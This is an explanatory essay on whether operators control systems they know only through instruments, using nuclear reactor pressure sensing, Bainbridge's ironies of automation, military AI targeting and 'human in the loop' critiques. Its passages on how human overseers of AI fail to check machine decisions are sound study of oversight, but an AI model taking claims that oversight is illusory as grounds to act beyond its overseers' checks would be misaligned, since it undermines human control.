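# Human control of systems that can be known only through instruments: nuclear plants and similar cases

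## How a reactor operator knows what the reactor is doing

In a nuclear power plant, uranium atoms split in the reactor's core. This splitting, called fission, gives off heat that boils water into steam, which drives a turbine and generator to make electricity. Operators, the licensed staff who run the plant, work from a control room where they cannot see, hear or feel the core. Almost everything they know about it comes through sensors, wiring and computers, which they can check only in part. Pilots in cloud and officers on watch for missile launches are in much the same position. People have long disputed whether someone in this position really controls the machine. The nuclear plant is a good case for examining that question because its operators have so little other information.

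A reactor is safe as long as the chain reaction stays within bounds, water covers the core, and something carries the heat away. In the chain reaction, each fission releases neutrons that split more atoms. Operators slow or stop it by inserting control rods, which absorb neutrons. If water doesn't cover the core, the fuel overheats. At roughly 1,200 °C, the metal tubes around the fuel begin to react with water, which damages the tubes and produces hydrogen, and at roughly 2,900 °C the fuel itself melts. Cooling has to continue even after the chain reaction stops, because the radioactive products of fission keep producing heat, about 6 percent of the full amount just after a shutdown.

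Operators cannot sense any of this directly. The second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, for example, is known for its 1979 accident but had an ordinary design. Its core held about 100 tons of uranium in 36,816 fuel rods, inside a steel vessel with walls about 22 cm thick. Up to 2.9 m of concrete and steel shielding surrounded the vessel, and a reinforced concrete containment building enclosed it all. The water in the vessel was at about 150 times atmospheric pressure, which kept it from boiling. A window into the vessel would not help, because neutrons and pressure are invisible and anyone close enough to look in would get a fatal dose of radiation.

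So operators work from measurements. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) likened a plant's instrumentation to a central nervous system in its 2011 overview of the field. The equipment monitors thousands of quantities and conditions, but it measures many of the important ones indirectly. Water level usually comes from the difference between the pressures at the top and bottom of a vessel, flow from the square root of the pressure drop across a narrowing in the pipe, and reactor power from the neutrons that reach a set of detectors, some of which are outside the vessel.

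Designers expect the state shown on a plant's displays (the indicated state) to differ from its actual state. They set safety systems to act at a point short of the true safety limit, and the IAEA wants that margin to cover the errors that make the measured value differ from the actual one.

### One reading, from the reactor to the panel

Reactor pressure is one of the simplest of these measurements. Japan's government appointed a committee to investigate the March 2011 accident at the Fukushima Dai-ichi plant. So much depended on which readings to believe that the committee first had to explain how the instruments worked. Its account, *The Damage and Accident Responses at the Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, describes the whole route of the pressure signal in Units 1 to 3.

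A pipe leads from the reactor vessel, about 5 m above the top of the fuel, to a small reservoir, the reference leg, which sits outside the vessel but inside the containment. From there a water-filled tube runs to an instrument rack in the surrounding reactor building. Pressure in the vessel pushes on the water, which pushes on one side of a thin diaphragm in a pressure transmitter, while air at atmospheric pressure pushes on the other side. A semiconductor sensor changes its electrical resistance as the net force changes, and a circuit amplifies this change and turns it into a direct current, 4 milliamps at the bottom of the measuring range and 20 at the top. The current travels by cable to the back of the control panel in the main control room, where a signal converter turns it into a voltage between 1 and 5 volts. That voltage drives the operator's display, sets off an alarm such as "high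 reactor pressure" when it reaches a preset value, and feeds the plant computer, which records it as a pressure.

A measurement chain is the route from a physical quantity through a sensor, signal, conversion and display to what the operator reads. In this chain, the operator is actually reading a voltage on a scale marked in units of pressure.

Each link works only under certain conditions. The tube has to be clear. The IAEA warns that such lines can clog, foul or trap gas, and the reading may then be badly wrong or slow to change. The transmitter has to withstand its surroundings. Transmitters of this type had survived 38 days in vapour at up to 100 °C without a fault, and the Investigation Committee thought it unlikely that they had failed in the accident. They also tolerate radiation well. After more than 530 hours at about 7.4 sieverts an hour, a rate that would probably kill a person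 exposed for one hour, a comparable transmitter's reading is off by only about 0.87 percent of its range, though heat could increase the error.

The wiring can also fail. Because the scale starts at 4 milliamps rather than zero, operators can distinguish a cut cable, which gives no current, from a true pressure reading. A slow drift gives no such sign. The transmitter also needs 24 volts of direct current, which normally comes from the plant's alternating supply, and some displays need the 120-volt alternating supply as well. When the damaged units at Fukushima lost their alternating supply, crews wired batteries in series to provide the 24 volts. If the transmitter works but the display doesn't, someone can still measure the current or voltage at the signal converter with an electrical tester and calculate the pressure by hand.

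The least obvious condition concerns the water in the tube. Its weight adds to the pressure on the diaphragm, by 90 kilopascals (kPa) in Units 1 and 3 and by 97 in Unit 2, which is what a column nine or ten metres tall would give. The instrument subtracts this as a fixed amount, and nothing in it checks that the water is still there. If some has boiled off, the subtraction is too large and the reading comes out low:

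indicated pressure = actual pressure − (assumed water column − real water column)

with both columns expressed in kPa. Every electrical part can be in perfect order while this happens. The error has a ceiling of 90 or 97 kPa, since the tube cannot lose more water than it held, and the Investigation Committee expected less in practice, because the stretch of tube outside the containment stays too cool to go on boiling. How much it matters depends on the moment. Reactors like those at Fukushima normally run near 7,000 kPa, so 90 is a little over 1 percent. In a reactor that has lost most of its pressure and has 300 kPa left, it is nearly a third of the true value. (The same water serves the water-level gauge, where its loss does far more harm.)

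Operators can also read the pressure from a Bourdon gauge on the rack in the reactor building. Inside the gauge, a metal tube flexes as the pressure of the water in it changes, which moves a needle. The gauge needs no electricity, so a blackout or a bad contact can't make it read wrong, and radiation affects it less. But somebody has to walk to it, and in a bad accident people may be unable to enter the reactor building. The gauge also isn't fully independent of the transmitter, because it is connected to a branch of the same water-filled line. If the line has lost its water, the gauge and the panel will both read low, and their agreement will seem to confirm the wrong reading. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly independent instruments wrong together.

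The Investigation Committee wrote of its own work that anyone who takes the readings as absolutely correct may misjudge the plant, but anyone who rejects them without good reason discards some of the few clues available. Operators face the same problem and have less time to resolve it.

### What the equipment does and what is left to the operator

Many sensor readings go to automatic equipment that acts on them without an operator. In the IAEA's simplest example, a sensor measures the water level in a tank, a controller compares it with the target, and an inlet valve opens or closes until the two match. When a reading crosses a limit, other equipment protects the plant by dropping the control rods into the core to stop the reaction (a "scram" or "trip"), starting emergency cooling, or sealing the containment. Designers almost always provide at least three separate channels and require at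 least two to agree, so that one faulty sensor neither blocks these actions nor triggers them needlessly.

According to the IAEA's *The role of automation and humans in nuclear power plants* (1992), fully automatic equipment already handled protection in almost all cases, typically with little scope for operators to intervene. The report predicted that the operator would become a "situation manager" who deals with whatever the designers had not foreseen. People can recognise patterns, work from incomplete information and catch their own mistakes, at least when they are not overloaded. Automation is fast and accurate and does not tire, but it may do badly when conditions differ from what its designers assumed.

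Regulators want operators to have time to work out what is wrong before they act. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, says that where a fault develops in less than about 30 minutes, safety systems should start automatically, and operators should not need to act for roughly the first half hour. The design should also prevent operators from cancelling a correct safety action but let them start one. IAEA guidance quoted in the guide suggests that safety analysts assume no operator action in the control room for 30 minutes, and none elsewhere in the plant for 60. These delays apply to faults that designers have planned for; in a severe accident operators may have to act sooner.

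To apply that rule, an operator has to judge whether a safety action is correct, mostly from the same readings that led the equipment to start it.

Operators also have alarms to direct their attention and procedures that set out what to check and what to do. Computers increasingly provide both. A safety parameter display calculates the status of the plant's most important safety functions and shows it as a simple diagram. A computer-based procedure can fetch the readings for each step and work through the step's logic, and some versions carry out several steps once the operator authorizes them. But no set of procedures covers every situation. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge found it ironic that plants train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence the instructions lack.

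Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. Automatic equipment runs the process, and a person monitors it, sets its goals and steps in when necessary. The person is "in the loop" if the system acts only after they decide, and "on the loop" if it acts by itself while they watch and can intervene. A reactor operator may be both in one shift, in the loop when starting a pump by hand an hour into a fault, and on the loop while a controller holds the level in a tank. A scram fits neither phrase well, because operators can start one but the equipment does not wait for them, and they should not be able to stop a scram that is correct.

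### Why the operator knows less than the equipment

The operator is often less able than the automatic equipment to determine the plant's state. This epistemic disadvantage has four parts, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

Reactor operators cannot perceive the process directly, so they lack a check on their instruments that people in most other jobs use without thinking about it. A driver whose speedometer sticks can look out of the window, but an operator whose pressure reading sticks can only look at other readings. Automatic equipment has the same limitation, because it depends on the same kinds of diaphragm and water-filled tube and also receives a wrong pressure reading if the water has boiled away.

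Operators also have limited ways to check a reading. They can compare channels, consider whether pressure, temperature and flow are consistent, have someone take a tester to the back of the panel, or send someone to the instrument rack. All of these checks take time, and some depend on the same sensing tube as the reading being checked.

If a decision can be fully specified, a computer can make it faster than a person can, taking more factors into account and using more exact criteria. Bainbridge argued that an operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if designers brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the job, there is little reason to trust that judgement to check the computer's decisions. Bainbridge called the monitor's job "an impossible task". The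 argument is strongest where a computer combines many signals, and weaker for a simple pressure trip, which compares one number with another.

Operators also have less time. Some failures in a pressurised water reactor, the type at Three Mile Island, happen within seconds. Bainbridge thought the operator could play no part in these, so the automatic response had to be reliable whatever it cost. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built. Slower faults are difficult for a different reason, which is that operators need time to understand what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a process by hand might come in a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get the feel of it. Someone who suddenly takes over from automatic equipment has not had that time. The 30-minute rule provides some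 of it, but only for faults that the safety systems can keep under control by themselves.

People disagree about whether an operator who acts on such readings controls the plant. One view is that an operator who must trust equipment that nobody in the room can check is only carrying out what the equipment indicates. Another is that the operator does control the plant if the readings change when the plant changes and the operator can work out the plant's hidden state from them, a property that engineers call observability. A third is that control has always belonged to the whole organisation of people and machines that designs, maintains, runs and inspects the plant, not to the operator alone. Others would give automatic systems the decisions that are too fast or too hidden for a person, and leave the rest to people.

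## The case that the operator is not in control

Nobody disputes that operators act on readings. Some psychologists, political theorists, lawyers and computer scientists conclude that operators have little control, or none. Most of them write about weapons or AI rather than reactors, but their reasoning fits a reactor too, and it goes roughly like this:

1. To control a process is to act on its actual state, so as to bring it to a chosen state or keep it there.
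2. The operator has only the indicated state.
3. The operator cannot check the indicated state independently of the equipment that produces it.
4. So a conscientious operator does what the indicated state calls for, and whatever produces the indicated state settles what the operator will do.
5. So the operator is not in control. The measurement chain is, or the people who designed it are.

Suppose an operator has to hold a damaged reactor at 300 kPa, but the water has boiled out of the sensing tube, so the panel reads 90 kPa low. A careful operator brings the reading to 300 kPa, which puts the reactor at 390 kPa. In general, if the target is *r* and the instrument reads low by *d*, an operator who matches the reading to the target exactly leaves the process at *r* + *d*. More skill doesn't help, because it only brings the reading closer to *r*.

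The case depends mostly on the claim that the operator cannot check the instruments. Relying on instruments alone is common and often harmless. A cook who doubts an oven's dial can put a second thermometer inside, find that the dial reads low, and allow for it. A reactor operator can do this for some faults, but not for a dry sensing tube, which makes the backup gauge read wrong too.

The argument also assumes that each reading calls for only one response. But where the procedures leave room for judgement, two conscientious operators may respond differently to the same readings.

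The strong conclusion is that the operator has no control. A weaker one is that the operator has less control than employers, courts and the public suppose. The operator who is 90 kPa off can still raise and lower the pressure, and has lost accuracy more than control. If the needle had stuck at 300, the operator would have had no control over the pressure and might not have known it. To reach the strong conclusion, a sceptic has to show that operators are normally in that second situation. The weaker conclusion requires only that instruments sometimes mislead and that operators often can't tell when.

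*Why Having 'Humans in the Loop' in an AI War is an Illusion* (Maoz, 2026) comes close to the strong conclusion, at least for military AI. A post on the forum LessWrong, *measure what the machine does not what it means*, summarises the argument as an "intention gap" between what an AI system calculates and what its overseer can understand before the weapon fires. Most other sceptics hold the weak conclusion, though some state it in strong terms.

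### How operators lose the ability to check

Even where a check exists, the operator may not be able to use it. Bainbridge traced this to the way designers divide the work. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them the rest. Operators also have to monitor the automatic equipment and take over when it fails, but automation weakens the skills they need for both.

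Operators find it hard to keep watching because so little happens. Vigilance experiments found that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a nearly unchanging display effectively for more than about half an hour. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails, and people stop watching equipment that has worked for a long time. Some plants make operators keep a log, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

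Automatic control can also hide a fault by correcting for it. If a tank starts to leak, the controller opens the inlet valve further, which keeps the level where it should be. Even if every reading on the panel is correct, an operator who looks only at the level sees nothing wrong until the valve is fully open and can no longer make up for the leak.

Taking over is hard because skill fades. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and swings back and forth around the target. Bainbridge argued that a once-experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may have become a beginner again. If the plant then responds oddly, the operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last adjustment was wrong. This matters for the sceptical argument because one way to test a suspect reading is to change something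 and see whether the reading responds as expected, which requires knowing what to expect.

Operators' knowledge of the process also fades without practice. People more easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by running it and seeing the results, so classroom teaching without practice mostly doesn't last. In 1983 many of the people monitoring automated plants had once run them by hand. Bainbridge worried that the plants relied on skills the next generation of operators would not have.

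As remedies, she proposed that operators control the process by hand for part of each shift or practise on simulators, though no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. She also suggested that the most successful automated systems, in which operators have to step in least often, may require the most spending on training them. Her argument therefore supports the weak conclusion, because how much control operators have depends partly on how much practice their employer pays for.

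### Three limits on the person who approves

In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, the political theorist Schwarz (2021) considers weapons that use AI to find targets and leave a person to approve the attack. One example is ATLAS, a US Army system for ground vehicles. Its software sifts sensor data and gives the operator a list of "objects of interest" to choose from. The Army wanted crews to find, identify and engage targets three times faster than they could by hand. Schwarz argues that operators of such systems face cognitive, epistemic and temporal limits.

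The cognitive limit arises because people reason quickly and automatically unless something makes them slow down. When they reason this way, they overlook doubts and don't ask what evidence is missing. Computers make this worse because people tend to follow a machine's recommendation over other evidence (automation bias) and readily attribute intentions and expertise to a machine they don't understand.

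The epistemic limit is that the operator doesn't know why the system picked a target. Schwarz cites a neural network that researchers trained to tell wolves from dogs. It relied on snow in the background, which someone who saw only the answer "wolf" could not have known. Schwarz contrasts this with an order from a human commander. The operator knows something about the commander's training and prejudices and can weigh them before deciding whether to object. Frequent software updates also make it hard to learn how the system behaves.

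A system's speed can limit the operator's control by leaving little time to intervene. Phalanx, an automated gun that defends ships, completes its task within seconds. Schwarz quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning about machines too fast for us to follow: "we may not know until too late, when to turn it off".

Schwarz is "doubtful" that people can keep enough control over such weapons to make a morally meaningful decision. Schwarz doesn't say this is impossible, and still thinks "meaningful human control" (roughly, control that responds to human reasons and leaves someone responsible) is worth having as a legal standard.

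These limits apply unevenly to a reactor. The cognitive limit applies most directly because it concerns people, not the machine. The epistemic limit is milder because a pressure transmitter doesn't learn from data, and engineers can specify exactly how it fails. An operator can therefore know the ways a reading might be wrong without knowing whether it is wrong now. Nuclear designers largely accept that operators are too slow for the fastest faults and assign those to automatic equipment.

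Some evidence comes from air defence systems, which have been in service for decades. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued automated features in 28 of these systems and studied failures in which such systems shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. As militaries automated more tasks, operators moved from active control to passive supervision, which left them with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". Bode and Watts think real control requires an operator to understand how the system chooses targets, where it is weak, and what is happening in the situation. The operator must also be able to scrutinise the machine's decision instead of over-trusting it, and to abort. The requirement to scrutinise decisions matches the sceptic's premise about checking. Despite the paper's title, Bode and Watts say only that control has become meaningless in some situations.

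### What "in the loop" leaves out

People often answer such worries by saying that there is a human in the loop. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object that the phrase can mean two different things. A friend who keeps you in the loop gives you information without expecting you to act, whereas a person in a control loop receives information from sensors and sends instructions back to the equipment. Companies and officials can use the phrase to suggest control when the person only receives information. The phrase doesn't specify who decides, who acts first, whether the machine goes ahead unless someone stops it, or whether stepping in has any effect.

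The law can encourage companies to put a person somewhere in an automated process, because some European data protection rights apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a related mistake, the "MABA-MABA trap", in which policymakers respond to an algorithm's shortcomings by inserting a human. The name comes from old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Wilson and colleagues cite a review of more than a hundred studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

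Only part of this criticism applies to a reactor. Wilson and colleagues criticize AI that sorts people or cases, where no circuit runs from sensor to controller to actuator and back. They accept that such a circuit is a real loop and that a supervisor can be part of one. A reactor operator who adjusts a valve and watches the level is part of such a loop.

Being in a real loop doesn't show that a person is exercising judgement. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares a person in the loop to a gate that the process has to pass through, and someone who clicks "approve" every time without thinking still fits that description.

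Baum and Laux therefore ask separately whether the person could have reached the same judgement independently. A radiologist can look at the scan itself as well as the AI's markings on it. A surgeon who sees the boundaries of a tissue only through an augmented-reality overlay cannot check the overlay this way. The reactor operator is much more like the surgeon. Baum and Laux argue that effective oversight needs an assessment at least partly independent of the system, and that dependence like the surgeon's erodes that independence. But they require only partial independence, and an operator who can check some readings by another route has some of it.

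Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2026), in *When does a control system compute?*, apply the theory of computing to the control loop. A digital thermostat controls a room's temperature in the same way that an automatic controller keeps a tank at its level. In an old car whose heater has only a power knob, the driver does the thermostat's job, turning the knob when they feel too hot or too cold. Horsman and colleagues' diagrams of the two systems differ only in the identity of the controller and the type of signal. They conclude that the human in the loop plays the part of a "control computer". The human computes for the plant, which stands in for the engineer who designed it. They admit that thinking of a human controller as "not being in control" is slightly counter-intuitive.

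Horsman and colleagues show that a person in a control loop may be serving somebody else's purpose. This differs from the strong conclusion, because such a person can still control the plant very well. A thermostat, for example, controls a room's temperature by keeping it at a target it doesn't choose. They also allow for exceptions. A driver who adjusts the heater for their own comfort is both the computer and the person it works for, but a driver who adjusts it to please a passenger is computing for the passenger. Similarly, a reactor operator who holds a water level where the engineers want it is only computing, but one who has to decide what to protect first in an accident that nobody planned for is also setting the target.

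### Blame without control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gives a reason to distrust the common argument that operators must be in control because we hold them responsible. An operator who had little control can take the blame for an accident and so protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. Elish finds this pattern in public reactions to Three Mile Island, the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, and the 2018 death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona.

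The Air France case shows how this can happen without anyone intending it. American rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over it. Regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. On Flight 447, ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, as designed. The crew, two of whom had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated Airbuses, let the plane stall, and all 228 people aboard died. By these standards the autopilot had worked correctly, so only the pilots could be counted as having failed.

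In the Uber case, the software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's own automatic brakes. Within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault, and would not rule out charges against the safety driver.

Elish does not think every automated system produces a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. Elish suggests two reasons why the manufacturer was blamed rather than the technician. The technician could learn of the fault only from patients who felt pain, and the public heard about the accidents only after investigators had traced the cause. At Three Mile Island and on Flight 447, by contrast, the operators knew that something was wrong, and news coverage began at once.

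None of this is evidence that operators lack control. Elish relies on the accident investigations to show that their control was limited, and asks who gets blamed. Elish doesn't say they had no control. The operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, and the Air France pilots had enough information to recover. But if people blame operators whether or not they had much control, blame can't show that they had it.

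### Operators who refuse

The obvious objection to the sceptics' claim that the equipment settles what operators do is that operators make choices, and some refuse to do what the equipment indicates. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant whose night-shift operators put it on manual control whenever no manager was around. She also cited an earlier finding that people let a computer do most of the work when they weren't busy, but overrode it much more often when they were. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, an officer in the Soviet air defence forces, received warnings of an imminent nuclear attack and correctly judged that the system had malfunctioned.

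Sceptics can reply that these choices are narrower than they look because the machine has already framed the options. The ATLAS operator can reject every object on the list but won't consider one the software left off. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) makes the general point that a person may keep the final decision while the system shifts their attention and confidence in ways that shape their judgement. In a control room, alarms influence which readings an operator looks at first, and procedures influence what the operator considers doing about them. Switching to manual gave even the night shift less control than it may have expected. Operators in manual move the valves themselves, but they still need instruments to see what the valves are doing, and switching to manual doesn't fix a faulty level sensor.

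This reply doesn't work so well against Petrov. A more trusting officer with the same warnings would have reported an attack. So the indicated state did not settle what Petrov did, and the fourth step of the sceptical argument is false as a general rule. Without that step, the strong conclusion doesn't follow. In the Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021), Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen attribute Petrov's decision to his understanding of the limits of machine analysis, which he did not have to get from the equipment. Petrov also had 30 minutes, and Leins and Kaspersen doubt that anyone could do the same with systems that decide in milliseconds. They also argue that nobody can meaningfully interact with sensors while a system is running, but this goes too far for a reactor, where a technician can measure the current behind the panel.

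The weak conclusion still holds, and Petrov's case helps make it more exact. Operators are in control to the extent that they can find independent grounds for doubting a reading. To do that, they need to know how the plant behaves and how its instruments fail, and they need time to think. Bainbridge worried that automation leaves them short of all three. Rejecting readings is not enough, since an operator who did so at random would reject them far more often than Petrov did and have no more control than one who always obeyed.

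## The case that control through instruments is real control

People who think the operator is in control can accept most of what the sceptics say about instruments without concluding that the operator is out of touch with the reactor. When a cyclist steers by sight, light strikes the retina, a signal travels along the optic nerve, and the brain interprets it. The cyclist can't inspect any of these steps while riding but still controls the bicycle, so acting on the end of a causal chain doesn't rule out control. The sceptic therefore has to find something wrong with the reactor's chain in particular, which requires knowing what a good chain does.

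### Seeing with a prosthetic eye

One answer comes from the philosophy of eyesight, where Lewis (1980), in *Veridical Hallucination and Prosthetic Vision*, asked what it takes for a person to see. The scene before someone's eyes can cause a visual experience that matches it without the person seeing it. In Lewis's example, a blind person has electrodes in the brain that produce the experience of a certain landscape whenever a light meter on the head registers enough light. By chance, the person is facing just such a landscape, and it is bright enough to switch the electrodes on.

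Seeing doesn't require ordinary eyes either. Lewis described a small television camera, worn on the head and connected to a computer that stimulates the brain to produce experiences matching the scene. He held that blind people would really see with this device, and he saw no need to limit how it might work inside.

If the scene had been different, the camera would have produced a different experience to match, while the light meter would have produced the same landscape or nothing. Philosophers call the camera's kind of link counterfactual dependence. Lewis wrote that "seeing is a capacity to discriminate". He required that a wide range of possible scenes would each cause a closely matching experience, and that the range divide into many groups, with scenes from different groups causing different experiences. The width of the range, the number of groups and the closeness of the match are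 all matters of degree, so there are borderline cases.

Lewis's test for seeing can also be applied to a gauge if we replace the scene with the pressure in a reactor and the experience with a reading. A working pressure transmitter passes, because a different pressure would have bent the diaphragm differently and produced a different current. It fails above the top of its measuring range, where all pressures give much the same reading. Lewis didn't require the experience to depend on the scene in every possible case. You can see now even though a powerful laser aimed at your eyes would have blinded you at once. Similarly, a gauge that a fire would destroy still works when there is no fire.

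Some of Lewis's stranger examples resemble faults in control-room instruments. A needle stuck at 300 kPa is right only by luck, when the pressure is also 300 kPa, as in his light meter example. In another example, a prosthetic eye with a loose wire produces meaningless splotches most of the time but works perfectly when the wire touches its contact. Lewis thought that the wearer sees at those moments, however rare they are. By the same reasoning, an intermittent gauge gives real information while its contact holds, although an operator who can't tell when that is can make little use of it.

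In another example, a person hallucinates while a computer predicts each hallucination and projects a matching picture on a screen in front of them. The experience always matches the picture but doesn't depend on it, since both result from earlier events in the brain. A panel lamp has the same defect if it responds to the command to close a valve rather than to the valve itself. The two nearly always agree because both follow the command, but if the valve sticks open, the lamp still indicates that it is closed.

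A dry sensing tube causes a different problem, because the reading still depends on the pressure but is too low. Lewis left open whether people whose experience is systematically wrong, but who know how to correct for it, still see. The question seems easier for control, since operators who know the size of the error can add it back without losing any control.

The case that Lewis found hardest involves a censor. A person's eyes work perfectly, but a censor stands ready to produce the experience they are now having if the scene would cause any other. Since the actual scene causes that experience anyway, the censor does nothing. Lewis concluded that the person doesn't see, because no other scene would have looked any different. Le Catt (1982), in *Censored Vision*, objected that the experience depends on the signal in the optic nerve, and the signal depends on the scene, even though the experience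 doesn't depend on the scene. Le Catt thought this "stepwise" dependence was enough for seeing. ("Bruce Le Catt" was a pseudonym of Lewis's, as Aeon's *Forging Philosophy* (2023) recounts.) In a postscript, reprinted in Noe and Thompson's *Vision and Mind* (2002), Lewis agreed that stepwise dependence explains why people are tempted to call this seeing, but kept to the original verdict.

The disagreement matters in practice. Suppose a faulty circuit monitors a pressure sensor and would hold the display at 300 kPa if the sensor registered anything else. While the pressure is 300 kPa, the circuit does nothing. A technician who tests the sensor alone finds it accurate, and one who feeds a test current to the display sees it respond correctly, yet the operator would miss any change in pressure. Control requires the display to depend on the pressure through the whole chain, so Lewis's verdict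 is the better one in this case.

Control also requires an instrument to register small changes around the actual state, a requirement that Lewis's main condition leaves out. The postscript discusses a suggestion by John Bigelow, the "Island Effect", in which the actual scene produces the right experience but any slightly different scene would not. A gauge might stick at 300 kPa whenever the pressure is between 280 and 320, and be accurate everywhere else. Its reading would depend on the pressure over a wide range, but it would not show the small departures from 300 that an operator trying to hold the reactor there most needs to notice.

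### Whether an instrument can become part of perception

A sceptic may answer that a prosthetic eye gives its wearer an experience of the scene, while a gauge only gives the operator a number to read. *Empiricism for cyborgs* (Toon, 2014) offers a way to narrow this gap in its discussion of a dispute about scientific instruments. Constructive empiricists, who follow the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, hold that we observe only what our unaided senses can detect. On their view, a microscope produces images, and we needn't believe that the images show real microbes. Scientific realists think we see the microbes themselves.

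Toon supports the realists with the extended mind thesis of Andy Clark and David Chalmers. In their best-known example, Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up a museum's address in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of Otto's memory, because a process we would count as thinking if it happened inside the head should also count if it happens outside. Toon applies this "parity principle" to perception. If a Martian had a mechanism in its head equivalent to a human eye plus a microscope, we would say the mechanism was part of the Martian's perception. A scientist's microscope differs only in being outside the skull, so it is part of the scientist's perception, and the scientist perceives microbes.

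Clark and Chalmers also wanted an external aid to be constantly present, directly available, and automatically trusted. A control panel may meet the first two conditions, but good operators don't trust it automatically. Toon replies that perception may not need these conditions, because a Martian whose microscope eye worked only after a good meal, and who sometimes doubted it, would still perceive with it. He accepts that without such conditions too many things might count as part of the mind, and that many philosophers reject the extended mind thesis altogether.

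A more damaging objection is that many instruments make a new object for the user to look at. The light that reaches your eye through an ordinary microscope has bounced off the specimen or passed through it. An atomic force microscope instead moves a fine tip across the specimen, and a computer builds a picture from the tip's movements. A person looking at that picture isn't seeing the specimen, much as a person looking at a photograph of Paris isn't seeing Paris. The Martian doesn't help here, because if it had a camera in its head and looked through a file of photographs, we would sooner call that memory than sight. It is also hard to imagine a creature getting around with an atomic force microscope in its head, since the device needs carefully prepared samples and protection from vibration.

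By this standard, operators don't perceive the pressure in a reactor, because the panel is a new object and no light from the core reaches their eyes. The objection seems right about perception, but it does little to weaken the case for control. A controller needs information that depends on the process in the right way, whether or not we call having it "perceiving". A thermostat, for example, controls a room's temperature without perceiving anything. The objection would matter if indirect information were always less trustworthy than direct observation.

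Ahmed (2025) argues in *The epistemological status of the direct and indirect observation distinction* that some direct observations are better than some indirect ones, but not because they are direct. How far we should trust an observation depends on the method, the theories needed to interpret it, and the circumstances. Ahmed's best example is the thermoscope, a forerunner of the thermometer. People first trusted thermoscopes because the readings matched how hot things felt, and later trusted them enough to correct their sense of touch.

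The first users of thermoscopes could check the readings against how warm things felt to the touch. Nobody has ever felt the pressure in a reactor, so trust in a pressure gauge has to rest on other evidence, such as tests against known pressures and the physics of diaphragms.

Elder (2024), in *On the “Direct Detection” of Gravitational Waves*, draws a narrower distinction that is useful for thinking about gauges. In 2015, detectors on Earth registered gravitational waves, which are ripples in space. Astronomers had inferred decades earlier that such waves exist, because radio signals showed that a pair of orbiting stars was losing energy. By Ahmed's account, Elder holds that confidence in the 2015 result rests mainly on models of the detector, which its builders can adjust and test, while the earlier result also relies on a model of the stars, which nobody can adjust. Ahmed doubts that this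 supports a strict contrast in reliability. But operators do have to trust both a model of how the gauge works and a model of how the plant behaves, and either can be wrong while the other is right.

### Working out what no gauge shows

Engineers often need to know a quantity that no sensor measures. They describe a system's state, its condition at one moment, by a list of numbers. The system is observable if they can work out the whole list from a correct model and the inputs and outputs over time. *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, by Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, defines a state as unobservable if a system that starts in it gives the same outputs as one that starts at zero, whatever the inputs. Rudolf Kalman introduced the idea of observability in 1960, according to the engineering society IEEE.

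For a linear system there is an exact test. Engineers write the system as

rate of change of state = *A* × state + *B* × input

reading = *C* × state

where *A*, *B* and *C* are matrices, or tables of fixed numbers. If the state has *n* numbers, they stack the matrices *C*, *CA*, *CA*² and so on up to *CA*ⁿ⁻¹. The system is observable if and only if this stack has rank *n*, which means that it contains *n* independent equations for the *n* unknowns. With a single sensor the stack is square, and the test is whether it has an inverse, as in the University of Illinois' *Observability* slides.

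Lecture notes from MIT (2010) sketch the reason. The effects of the inputs are known, so they can be set aside. Applied to the state, *C* then gives the reading, *CA* gives its rate of change, *CA*² gives the rate at which that rate changes, and so on. If every row turns some nonzero state into zero, that state has no effect on the reading at any time. Rows beyond the *n*th add nothing, because they are combinations of the earlier ones.

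Suppose a gauge on a water tank shows 6.00 m, but its reading is the true level plus an unknown constant error, or bias. The state consists of the level *h* and the bias *b*, and *C* is (1, 1) because the reading is their sum.

If the level is constant, neither number changes, so *CA* is (0, 0). The stack has rank 1, so there is only one equation for two unknowns. A level of 4 m with a bias of 2 m gives a constant reading of 6.00 m, and so does a level of 5 m with a bias of 1 m. The operator can't distinguish these cases by watching the gauge for longer.

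Now suppose the operator knows that the tank is draining, and that its level falls exponentially at 0.1 per hour. *CA* becomes (−0.1, 0), the rank is 2, and the system is observable. Ten hours later the gauge shows 3.47 m. By then the level has fallen to *e*⁻¹, or about 0.368, of its starting value, and the bias has not changed:

*h* + *b* = 6.00

0.368*h* + *b* = 3.47

Subtracting gives 0.632*h* = 2.53, so the level was 4 m at the start and the bias is 2 m. The tank now holds 1.47 m of water, not the 3.47 m on the display.

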